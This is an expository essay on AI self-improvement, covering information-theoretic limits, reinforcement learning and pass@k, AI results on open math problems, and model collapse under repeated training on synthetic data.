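The answer changes if the technician picks one of ten suggestions, or ignores them all and tries 70 °C because a similar glue failed there. Two substitutions would show who is directing the search. If the search goes just as well with a technician who follows every instruction exactly, the model was directing it. If the search still goes well when random suggestions replace the model's, the technician was directing it. If both changes ruin the search, it depends on the model and the technician together.

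EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, would probably have failed the first test. Ren and colleagues report that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted its output and removed unproductive rules. The improvement therefore came from the program and its user together.

The person's share can also shrink without anyone deciding that it should. Branwen describes chess tournaments for teams of people and computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions, and by about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

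Speed gives companies a further reason to take people out of the loop. If people account for half the time a process takes, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed. But if the glue needs an hour in the oven and the technician needs a minute to load it, replacing the technician saves less than 2% of the time. The incentive is much stronger where experiments run on computers. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that goes from idea to finished paper on its own, and one of its papers passed peer review at a workshop. (Despite the name, it is the kind of autonomous agent that Bengio wants to avoid.)

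None of this determines whether the model improves. After ten tests, the technician remembers the temperature at which the glue fails. No matter who loaded the oven, the model retains that temperature only if a developer trains it on the result or a scaffold saves it. A chatbot could recommend many experiments, and change the world considerably, without learning how any of them turned out.

Bengio's rule complicates even this step. If a laboratory retrains the Predictor on experiments that the Predictor recommended, its answers have influenced its own training data. The 2026 paper forbids using the effects of answers as a reward, which seems to allow recording the results as ordinary observations. But it also says that the outcomes of deployment must not affect the selection of future Predictors, and a strict reading of that would exclude the laboratory's most useful data.

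The distinction between generating and acting therefore depends on the system a model is part of, not on the kind of model it is. Two facts about the system matter: who turns the model's outputs into actions, and whether the results return to the model in a lasting form. The first affects how fast the feedback loop runs and who is responsible for the actions. The second matters more for self-improvement, because a model can learn from an experiment that a person carried out and can fail to learn from one that it ran itself.

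## Whether computation can take a model beyond its training data

The claim that a model can't go beyond its training data could mean that it will never learn a fact about the world that its data contain no information about, such as how one depot of a delivery company records its times. This follows from a theorem. The claim could also mean that the model will never reach a conclusion nobody has written down, even if its data contain everything it needs. This is false, since AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. People arguing about self-improvement often mistakenly use the theorem to support this second claim.

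### What thinking cannot add

The theorem is the data-processing inequality, which came up earlier as a limit on closed loops. Let M be an unknown fact about the world, D the data a model has, and Y anything the model works out from D, perhaps with the help of random numbers that have nothing to do with M. Then

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D)

where I, the mutual information, measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. The proof is short. There are two ways to divide up what D and Y together reveal about M:

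I(M; D, Y) = I(M; D) + I(M; Y | D)

I(M; D, Y) = I(M; Y) + I(M; D | Y)

Y comes from D alone, so it provides no further information about M once D is known. The last term in the first line is therefore zero. The last term in the second line can't be negative, so I(M; Y) is at most I(M; D).

Suppose the depot records its times in either minutes or hours, and the two are equally likely. If nothing in the model's data depends on which unit it uses, I(M; D) is zero, and the model will guess right half the time however long it thinks. Now suppose the data include an invoice for old software, and this evidence makes hours 70% likely. A perfect reasoner would answer "hours" and be right 70% of the time. No reasoner with the same data could be right more often, though a bad one might become 99% sure of its answer.

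A model that overlooked the invoice would still be right only 50% of the time, but it could reach 70% by reasoning further about what it had read. The inequality limits accuracy to 70%, but it doesn't determine how far below that limit a model starts or how hard the limit is to reach.

### Searching a list

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give an example in which the improvement can be measured exactly. They are sceptical that language models will improve themselves without outside correction, but they don't think the data-processing inequality settles the question.

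Imagine a list of n positions that contains a single 1 and otherwise only zeros. M is the position of the 1, and it could be anywhere. The list identifies M completely, but a searcher has time to look at only the first b positions. On average, what the searcher sees provides

I(M; T_b) = log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) · log₂(n − b)

bits of information about M, where T_b is the record of the search. With 1,024 positions, the list fixes the answer at log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A searcher who inspects 512 positions finds the 1 half the time and then has all 10 bits. The other half of the time, the searcher has only ruled out half the list, which is worth 1 bit. The average is 5.5 bits. Inspecting 256 positions gives about 2.8 bits, and inspecting 768 gives 8. The list stays the same throughout, and so does the ceiling of 10 bits.

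Zenil and colleagues generalise this to what they call accessible information, which is the most that any procedure within a computing budget b can extract from the data:

I_b^acc = max I(M; A(D)), over all procedures A that fit within b

(They also allow for fixed background knowledge, which the formula above omits.) A bigger budget can't lower this quantity, because every procedure that fitted the old budget also fits the new one, and no budget can raise it above I(M; D). So spending more computation on the same data can give a model more usable information without exceeding that limit.

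The definition is hard to apply to a real language model because nobody can check every procedure that would fit within its budget. Zenil and colleagues offer it as a way to distinguish the two limits, not as a new measure of information. The gap can be enormous. For example, the product of two very large primes completely determines both primes, but finding them from the product may take more computation than anyone has.

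On this account, a system can be open-ended in two ways. It can reach consequences already implicit in its data by searching longer or representing a problem differently, or it can change the data by making new observations. Zenil and colleagues point out that scientists constantly alternate between the two, using a theory to design an experiment and the result to develop a better theory.

### How much there is to learn

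Mutual information is an awkward tool for thinking about deduction because it doesn't count what mathematicians learn by proving theorems. A theorem follows from its axioms with certainty, so it gives no new information to an observer who knows the axioms and has unlimited computing power.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem about AlphaZero. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning algorithm are both short, and no human games went into its training, yet the result was a large network that played better than any person. The problem is where the information in that network came from. Under standard theory, the network contains hardly any information, because a short program could reproduce it if it ran for long enough. Finzi and colleagues think the theory goes wrong by assuming an observer with unlimited computing power.

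Their alternative is epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Suppose an observer with limited computing time wants to describe a dataset as briefly as possible, using a model of the data plus a list of whatever the model fails to predict:

total length = length of the model + length of the data when encoded with its help

Among the models that run within the time limit, the observer picks the one with the smallest total. The length of that model is the data's epiplexity for that observer. The rest of the total is the time-bounded entropy, which covers everything that looks like noise to an observer with that much computing power.

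A file that repeats "ab" a million times has almost no epiplexity, because a tiny model predicts it perfectly. A file of random digits also has almost none, because no model, however long, can predict them. A collection of chess games has a lot, because representing openings, threats and plans improves a model's predictions by enough to justify the model's extra length. A rough way to measure epiplexity is to train a network on the data and find the area between its loss curve and its final loss. The random digits give no area because the loss never falls, and "ab" gives very little because the loss falls at once. The chess games give a large area because the loss keeps falling for a long time.

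Computation can create epiplexity, the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. The rules of the Game of Life fit in a few lines, and an observer with unlimited time could predict any grid by running them. An observer who can't run every step does better to learn about gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, and what happens when they collide. The best model for this observer can be longer than the program that produced the data. In that sense, a system can learn more from data than someone put into the process that generated it. Computation can also produce data that such an observer can't learn from. A pseudorandom generator is a short program, but its output looks like pure noise to anyone without its key.

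This explains how self-play can teach a network so much without outside data, but it does not mean that every closed system will learn something worthwhile. Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity does not guarantee that what a model learns will help with any particular task. Epiplexity also does not measure truth. A long, consistent encyclopaedia of an imaginary country could have high epiplexity, and a model trained on it would learn a great deal without learning about any real country.

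### Restating a small collection of documents

Epiplexity also depends on how the data are arranged. Finzi and colleagues note that language models learn English better from left to right than from right to left, although the text is the same. Rewriting a text can therefore make it more useful for training even if it adds no facts.

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) tested this on a small collection of documents with a reading-comprehension test. Pretraining usually uses huge amounts of text, in which important facts appear many times in different forms. A company's manuals or a set of specialist articles may mention each fact only once, so a model trained on them learns rather little. The researchers tried to make up for this by having a language model paraphrase the documents repeatedly, but the benefit of further paraphrases quickly shrank.

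The EntiGraph method first lists the people, places and ideas in the documents. A language model then writes new passages about how these are related. Suppose one page says that an engineer designed a depot's sorting line, and another says that the line jams in cold weather. EntiGraph might produce a passage connecting the engineer's design to the cold, a link that the original pages imply but don't state.

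In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo turned 1.3 million tokens of real text into 455 million tokens of synthetic text, about 350 times as much. Training a model on the synthetic text improved its accuracy by 80% as much as letting it consult the original documents while answering. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents the same experiment as a step towards models that learn more from limited data.

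GPT-4 Turbo wrote the text and another model learned from it, so the experiment did not show a model teaching itself. The second model may also have picked up some of GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge and skill. But the test questions were about the documents, so the central result probably doesn't depend on that transfer. A model can train on a text and still fail to learn much of what is in it, and more computation can help it learn some of the rest.

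### A chess player better than its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Transcendence* whether a model trained only to imitate chess players could become better than all of them. They trained networks with 50 million weights to predict the next character in game records from Lichess, a chess website. They limited each network's training data to games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. They did not give the networks the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

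At a temperature near zero, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 scores about 95% against one rated 1000. The network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

A network that copies a group of players exactly can't play better than the best of them, because its moves are an average of theirs. Edwin Zhang and colleagues prove this for an idealised setting and then show how a low sampling temperature can let the network exceed that limit. Suppose three players each find the best move in a certain position half the time, and otherwise each makes a different mistake. A network that imitates them plays the best move 50% of the time and each of the three mistakes about 17% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the most probable move, which is the best one. Lowering the temperature works like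 a vote among the players in which their individual errors cancel out.

Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. A weak player can play fairly sensibly for thirty moves and then lose the game with one blunder. For the network capped at 1000, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

The same reasoning explains why the network trained on players rated up to 1500 failed. The paper suggests that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. Players rated 1500 miss many of the same things, and a vote can't correct an error that most of the voters share. Consistent with this explanation, moves in the same position varied less in the data with the higher cap.

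Silver and Sutton's ceiling of human data is therefore higher than the ability of the best person in the data, because people know different things and make different mistakes. But Edwin Zhang and colleagues say they found only that the network removed the players' errors. Nothing in their experiment suggests that it discovered ideas that none of the players had.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

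Researchers disagree in a similar way about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the method behind most of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. They agree that it makes models more accurate, but some think it teaches models to solve problems they could not solve before, while others think it only makes them more reliable at what they could already do, as sharpening does.

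The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, the result is about 23%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, but a problem that the model solves only once in a hundred attempts counts almost fully towards pass@256, so a high pass@256 shows that the model can solve many of the problems occasionally, even if it can't solve them reliably.

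Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did clearly better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts before RLVR than after. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RLVR, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

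Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the share of problems it solves in many attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems, and training raises that to 80% on half of them and lowers it to zero on the others. Accuracy on a single attempt rises from 1% to 40%, but pass@256, the expected share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, falls from 92% to 50%. Most users would prefer the trained model, but someone with a good way to check answers and plenty of computing power might prefer the original.

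The original models could have found the correct answers by guessing. The answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the worked solutions for the hardest problems. On AIME, the original model had produced at least one valid solution in five of the six clear cases. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is almost impossible.

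They also measured how likely the original model was to produce the trained model's solutions. These solutions were at least as likely as the ones the original model typically writes, though the comparison covered only two problems. From all this they concluded that the original model sets an upper bound on what RLVR can achieve. Distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, did raise pass@k at every k. This makes sense, because the stronger model supplies information from outside the original model.

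Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result, and they did not claim it was a law. They suggested that models might need better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment to discover anything new.

### Replies to the pass@k result

Longer training seems to help in some cases. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites ProRL, a 2025 paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, as evidence that long, carefully controlled training can expand the set of problems a model can solve.

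Another reply is that pass@256 is a biased test. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that developers usually sample only about eight answers per problem during training. If one of the eight is right, the model's chance of solving the problem on each try is probably near 1 in 8, which already puts pass@256 within about one part in 10¹⁵ of 100%. Further training on that problem can raise accuracy but can't noticeably raise pass@256. It can also make the model's answers less varied, which lowers pass@256 on other problems. Pass@256 would therefore tend to fall even if the model were also learning to solve new problems.

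Jinkun Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided most of this loss and lowered accuracy very little. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before.

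The original model might still have been able to solve those problems, since a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success at each attempt would fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time. Stronger evidence comes from a further experiment, in which training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. So the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found depends partly on which problems developers train on, and for how long.

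Cai and colleagues point out a different obstacle. Just as R-Zero's solver learns nothing from a problem when all ten of its answers match, a model learns nothing from a problem it always gets wrong, because every answer earns the same reward. The model therefore learns least from problems just beyond its reach.

Their remedy is to give the model a little help at that boundary. In each of three rounds, they drew 256 answers per problem to find problems the model almost never solved. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these, then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. This supports Yue and colleagues as much as it answers them, because the help came from a teacher. But moving the boundary took surprisingly little outside help, about 60 worked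 solutions in all.

Other researchers have studied the models' internals, with mixed results. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes which answers a model gives but not how it internally represents errors in arithmetic. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable effect on reasoning early in training but did by the end. It concludes that RLVR created these features, though they could also have been present from the start without affecting the model's reasoning. The two findings are compatible, since a model could gain new features and still represent arithmetic errors as it did before.

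Reinforcement learning may teach models to combine skills. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned simple skills from worked examples, then learned to chain them together through reinforcement learning. It also reports that some problems remain unlearnable even when the model sometimes solves them and earns the reward.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the limit depends on the original model, the task and the length of training. It also notes that, in theory, standard training can't make a model produce an answer that originally had a probability of exactly zero. But language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so no text is strictly out of reach, and what matters in practice is how rare the right answer is.

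For long tasks, this dispute nearly disappears, because small gains at each step multiply. If a proof has 1,000 steps, raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99.9% raises the chance of writing the whole proof from about 1 in 10⁴⁶ to about 37%. No realistic number of samples could make up for the lower reliability. The training has added no new kind of step, but the model can now prove something it could not prove before. The odds are better in real proofs, because a model can notice a mistake and go back. Yue and colleagues' result holds for problems short enough that a few hundred attempts can cover the possibilities, and it gives little guidance about tasks that take hours or days.

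### Solutions that nobody had written

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether models can go beyond their training data, because no text contains the answers. As of July 2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* described AI's results in research mathematics as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions. The number of such results grew rapidly that autumn.

In mid-2025, AI made headlines by winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, djbinder reported that by December 2026, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. These problems include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved in November with the company's Claude models.

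OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and on 6 October released results on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that only 78 of these results were counterexamples, so a search for single cases that refute general claims would not explain most of them. The model completely solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, at a cost that Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

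These results are consistent with a model combining known methods in new ways, but not with a model that can only repeat or blend conclusions it has read. The mathematician Roman Sauer described an example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Sauer's favourite trick, which he had used in a paper with Sabine Braun, is to replace a manifold (a kind of curved space) with an object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used the trick in its solutions to two of the problems, which Sauer said "could not be farther apart". The trick was in the literature, but nobody had seen that it would solve either problem.

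Recombining known methods, which is all a sceptic might see here, is not much of a limit in mathematics if it can settle dozens of open problems in a few months. Sauer introduced the story with a common saying among mathematicians that each of them has only a few tricks and keeps reusing them.

The results are weaker evidence about self-improvement, because proving one theorem does not by itself make a model better at proving the next. People also chose the problems. Many of the proofs came with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the results do not show that models could have succeeded without an external check. That check is still computation, though, and adds no observations of the world, because its result follows from the axioms and the proof.

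Mathematics is also the most favourable case for computation, because the axioms usually determine the answer to a question. In other fields, the available data settle some questions but not others, and it can be hard to tell which. The temperature at which a glue fails may follow from its chemical formula and the laws of physics. A model with enough computing power might be able to calculate it, although heating one sample would probably be cheaper. But if the tin in the laboratory contains an impurity that no record mentions, no calculation from those records can reveal it, and someone has to heat a sample to find out when that glue fails.

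## What happens when a model is trained repeatedly on its own output

Suppose a developer has a language model write a large amount of text, trains a new model on all of it, and repeats the process with the new model. The developer doesn't remove bad text or add text from other sources. The models change only because each one copies the last imperfectly, and these errors add up over many rounds.

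### Perfect and imperfect copies

Let Q be the distribution of text that the current model produces and R that of its successor. The successor trains by lowering its loss on samples from Q. Zenil and colleagues split its expected loss into the entropy of Q and the distance between the two distributions:

E[−log R(x)] = H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ R), for x drawn from Q

The successor can't affect H(Q), and the distance is zero only when R = Q, so by this standard the best possible successor is an exact copy.

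The loss also penalises a successor that is correct more often than the original model. In the earlier example, a model wrote a faulty median program six times in ten and a correct one four times in ten. If these are the only two programs, a successor that keeps those proportions has an expected loss of about 0.67. A successor that writes the correct program six times in ten has an expected loss of about 0.75, so training would push it back towards the faulty program. Methods that do improve a model by training it on its own answers avoid this by changing the text first. Majority voting, for example, discards the less common answers.

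Training also has to use a finite sample. In the simplest case that Zenil and colleagues analyse, a model chooses from a fixed list of outputs and writes N of them, and its successor gives each output the share it had in that sample. They measure diversity as the chance that two random outputs differ:

V = 1 − Σᵢ qᵢ²

where qᵢ is the probability of output i. On average, each generation keeps a fraction 1 − 1/N of the diversity:

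E[V(successor)] = (1 − 1/N) · V(current model)

To see why, take two outputs from the successor. With probability 1/N, both come from the same item in the sample, so they match. Otherwise they come from separate draws from the old model, which differ as often as any two of its outputs. With N = 100, each generation loses 1% of the diversity on average, leaving about 37% after 100 generations (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With N = 1,000,000, the loss over 100 generations is about 0.01%.

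However, even a large sample can miss the rarest outputs. If a model produces some output once in N attempts on average, the chance that a sample of N misses it is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which is about 37% for any large N. In this simple case, no later model can produce an output that the sample missed, though a real network would still give it a tiny probability.

The process does not select for better outputs. An output's share may rise or fall in any generation, but its expected share stays the same. If the process runs until only one output is left, each output's chance of surviving equals its original share, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. If many developers started with the median model, about 60% of them would end up with a model that wrote only the faulty program and 40% with one that wrote only the correct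 program, so average accuracy would still be 40%.

### The collapse experiments

In a *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues gave the name "model collapse" to the degeneration of models trained on earlier models' output. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare events. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. Finite sampling is the main cause, but errors can also arise because a network cannot represent the data exactly or because training does not find the best weights.

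"The Curse of Recursion" tested repeated training on generated text using OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so at 34 the model was as uncertain as if choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. The model was then given each block of 64 tokens and generated the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model was trained on that dataset and generated another, and so on.

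When the researchers kept none of the original data, later models did worse on real articles. They increasingly produced text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, a ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance got only slightly worse when the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation.

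The models did not get worse indefinitely, even without the original data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that in a 2023 version of the paper the error rose, fell back a little and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The models generated text with beam search, which may also have sped up the narrowing. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations, so the text was probably less varied than random samples would have been.

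### Keeping the old data

These experiments replaced all or most of the data in each round, but developers don't delete the existing web whenever they release a model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with accumulating it, which means adding each model's output to everything collected before. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The results for a model with 9 million weights were as follows (a lower loss is better):

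| Training data | Loss, round 1 | Loss, round 4 | Loss, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated | 1.82 | 1.74 | – |
| Replaced each round | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Replaced by a larger synthetic set each round | 1.82 | 2.18 | – |
| Replaced, with text sampled at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |

The third row shows that having more data doesn't explain the whole difference, because the loss still rose when the synthetic dataset grew as fast as the accumulated one. What helped was keeping the original stories. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories, so the experiment did not compare human text with machine text.)

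The researchers also proved a version of this result for linear regression, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data that the previous model generated. If c is the first model's expected error, the error after n rounds is

c · n, if new data replace the old

c · (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²), if data accumulate

When data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the dataset. Its noise therefore shifts the model by 1/i as much as it would if each round's data replaced the previous round's, and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The sum of these 1/i² terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds are run. After 100 rounds, the error has grown a hundredfold when data are replaced but by only 64% when they accumulate.

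Accumulation worked less well for images. With a type of image generator called a variational autoencoder, trained on photographs of faces, the error kept rising slowly even though the original photographs stayed in the dataset. The generated faces still varied in major ways, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

Later theory partly explains these mixed results. *When Models Don't Collapse* proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, keeping the original data while adding model output can prevent collapse, even as the real share of the data shrinks towards zero. It also proves that without some of these assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast even if the original data are kept.

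### How much outside data is enough

A developer can also add data from outside in every round. Zenil and colleagues model this as a mixture:

Qₜ₊₁ = aₜ · P + (1 − aₜ) · Qₜ

P is the distribution of the outside data, Qₜ is the model after t rounds, and aₜ is the share of outside data in the next update. Each round multiplies the difference between the model and P by 1 − aₜ, so the fraction of the initial error left after t rounds is the product

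(1 − a₀) · (1 − a₁) · … · (1 − aₜ₋₁)

One might expect the error to persist if the outside share shrinks to nothing, but that depends on how fast it shrinks. If the share is 1/(t + 2), the updates use 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and the product is

1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 · … · t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1)

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it. About 9% of the error is left after ten rounds and 0.1% after a thousand, so it eventually vanishes. If the share is instead 1/(t + 2)², the updates use 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16, and the product is

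3/4 · 8/9 · 15/16 · … = (t + 2)/(2(t + 1))

On the faster schedule, about 55% of the original gap between the model and the outside data remains after ten rounds, and the share never falls below 50%. Suppose a model uses a spelling 30% of the time and the outside data use it 10% of the time. The model's figure approaches 10% on the slower schedule but levels off near 20% on the faster one.

Unless some update consists entirely of outside data, the error vanishes only if the shares of outside data add up to infinity. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, but 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … converges to about 0.64. This assumes that each model learns its mixture exactly. With finite samples, the sample size must also grow fast enough for the outside data to outweigh the noise. Zenil and colleagues show that (t + 2)² samples per round are enough when the shares follow the first series.

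In the accumulation experiment, the original stories made up half the data in the second round and a third in the next. These shares follow the slower schedule, but the match isn't exact because the rest of the data came from all the earlier models, not only the latest.

### Whether synthetic data always lead to collapse

Some researchers still describe collapse as very hard to avoid. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says it is inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data and that even a small proportion of such data can cause it. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that a dataset with as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

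Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to an error that grows without limit. In one experiment with accumulating data, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse. In the 0.1% result, a model stops benefiting from more data, which is a serious problem for a developer but doesn't mean that each generation is worse than the last.

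In the simplest sampling model, the expected number of generations before total collapse, when only one output remains, is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that, with as much text as the public web contains, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. They do expect models to lose some rare material, and think this deserves more attention. As the earlier calculation showed, an item that appears only once in a dataset can disappear in the first round.

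Recent findings on mixtures of real and synthetic data conflict. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) lists studies in which a little synthetic data did significant damage, others in which mixing prevented collapse, and others in which synthetic data helped. The share of synthetic data alone is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. It matters more whether the original data remain and whether anything selects among the outputs.

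### How selection gives the process a direction

A model can avoid collapse without improving, since a perfect copy is no better than the original. In the regression example, accumulation limits the growth of the error, but the first model is still the best. In the mixture model, outside data pull the model towards P but never past it.

Loss fell slightly as synthetic stories accumulated, but much of this apparent gain could have come from extra training, since each later model made one pass through a larger dataset. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a version with a fifth of the stories, loss fell from 2.56 in the first round to 2.28 in the fourth. Training the first model on the same real stories three times lowered its loss to 1.99.

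Selecting which outputs a model is trained on can improve it. Suppose a model writes programs in pairs, 40% of them correct. A test keeps one program from each pair, choosing a correct one if there is one, and the next model reproduces the selected programs exactly. The share of correct programs rises to 64% after one round, 87% after two and 98% after three. If the test wrongly prefers faulty programs, the share falls to 16% after one round and about 3% after two. Without a test, it stays at 40% on average.

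In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) measured how much selecting among a model's answers could improve accuracy. They trained a network to calculate the eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) of small matrices. Its ordinary answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of the matrices. When the researchers generated 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of the matrices. But the candidate to which the network gave the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2%, so the network often produced a good answer that its own probabilities did not identify.

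The check doesn't have to be perfect. For a simple classifier with two possible labels and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues prove that training succeeds if the share of wrong labels before selection is below

p\* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

where φ is the chance that the verifier keeps a correct label and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. If it keeps 80% of the correct labels and 20% of the wrong ones, p\* is 0.8. With 1,000 labels of which 700 are wrong, it would keep 240 correct labels and 140 wrong ones, so the correct ones would be in the majority. Above the threshold, wrong labels outnumber correct ones even after selection, and the classifier learns the opposite of the truth.

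In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran ten generations of self-training with two larger language models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They measured compositionality, or how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. Without selection, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so anyone who stopped early could have mistaken the process for self-improvement. Keeping a random 70% of the passages did not prevent the decline, but keeping the best 70% did, which shows that the benefit came from selection and not merely from using less data. An even larger model judged the passages by testing whether a reader could recover their content. Every generation started from the same pretrained model, so the human text in its original training still influenced the results.

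Selection can also improve a model that trains only on its own output. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images. Without a verifier, the digits degenerated. When an outside verifier removed poor images, the digits became about as sharp as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real examples. This contradicts the claim that collapse is inevitable without fresh real data, although the verifier supplied knowledge the generator lacked.

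Yi and colleagues cite a theoretical result that repeatedly selecting outputs for a reward eventually leaves only those with the highest reward, so the model loses variety. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes this kind of selection as an implicit way of training a model on preferences. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that even when a reward model selected the data, performance rose and then fell if every round used the same amount of synthetic data. Performance generally improved more steadily when the amount increased each round.

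The verifier's mistakes also limit the gains. In a linear model, Yi and colleagues prove that repeated selection eventually makes the generator match the verifier's standard, even if that standard is wrong. If the verifier's standard for a 7 wrongly included a bar, the early rounds might still produce clearer digits, but the generator would eventually draw only crossed sevens. A stricter verifier would change how quickly this happened, but not the final result.

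## How far a model's own judgement can replace an external check

The verifiers that prevented collapse in those experiments all came from outside the model being trained. A closed loop has no such verifier, so the model has to judge its own outputs. Researchers can measure how well this works by training one copy of the model on its own judgements and another on true answers, then comparing the two.

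### Marking its own logic puzzles

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with Knights and Knaves puzzles. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the task is to work out who is which. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Ben were a knight, Ann would be one too, but then her statement about Ben would be false. So Ben is a knave and Ann is a knight. Two people allow four combinations and eight allow 256, so adding people makes the puzzles harder. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, which a program can compare with the model's answer.

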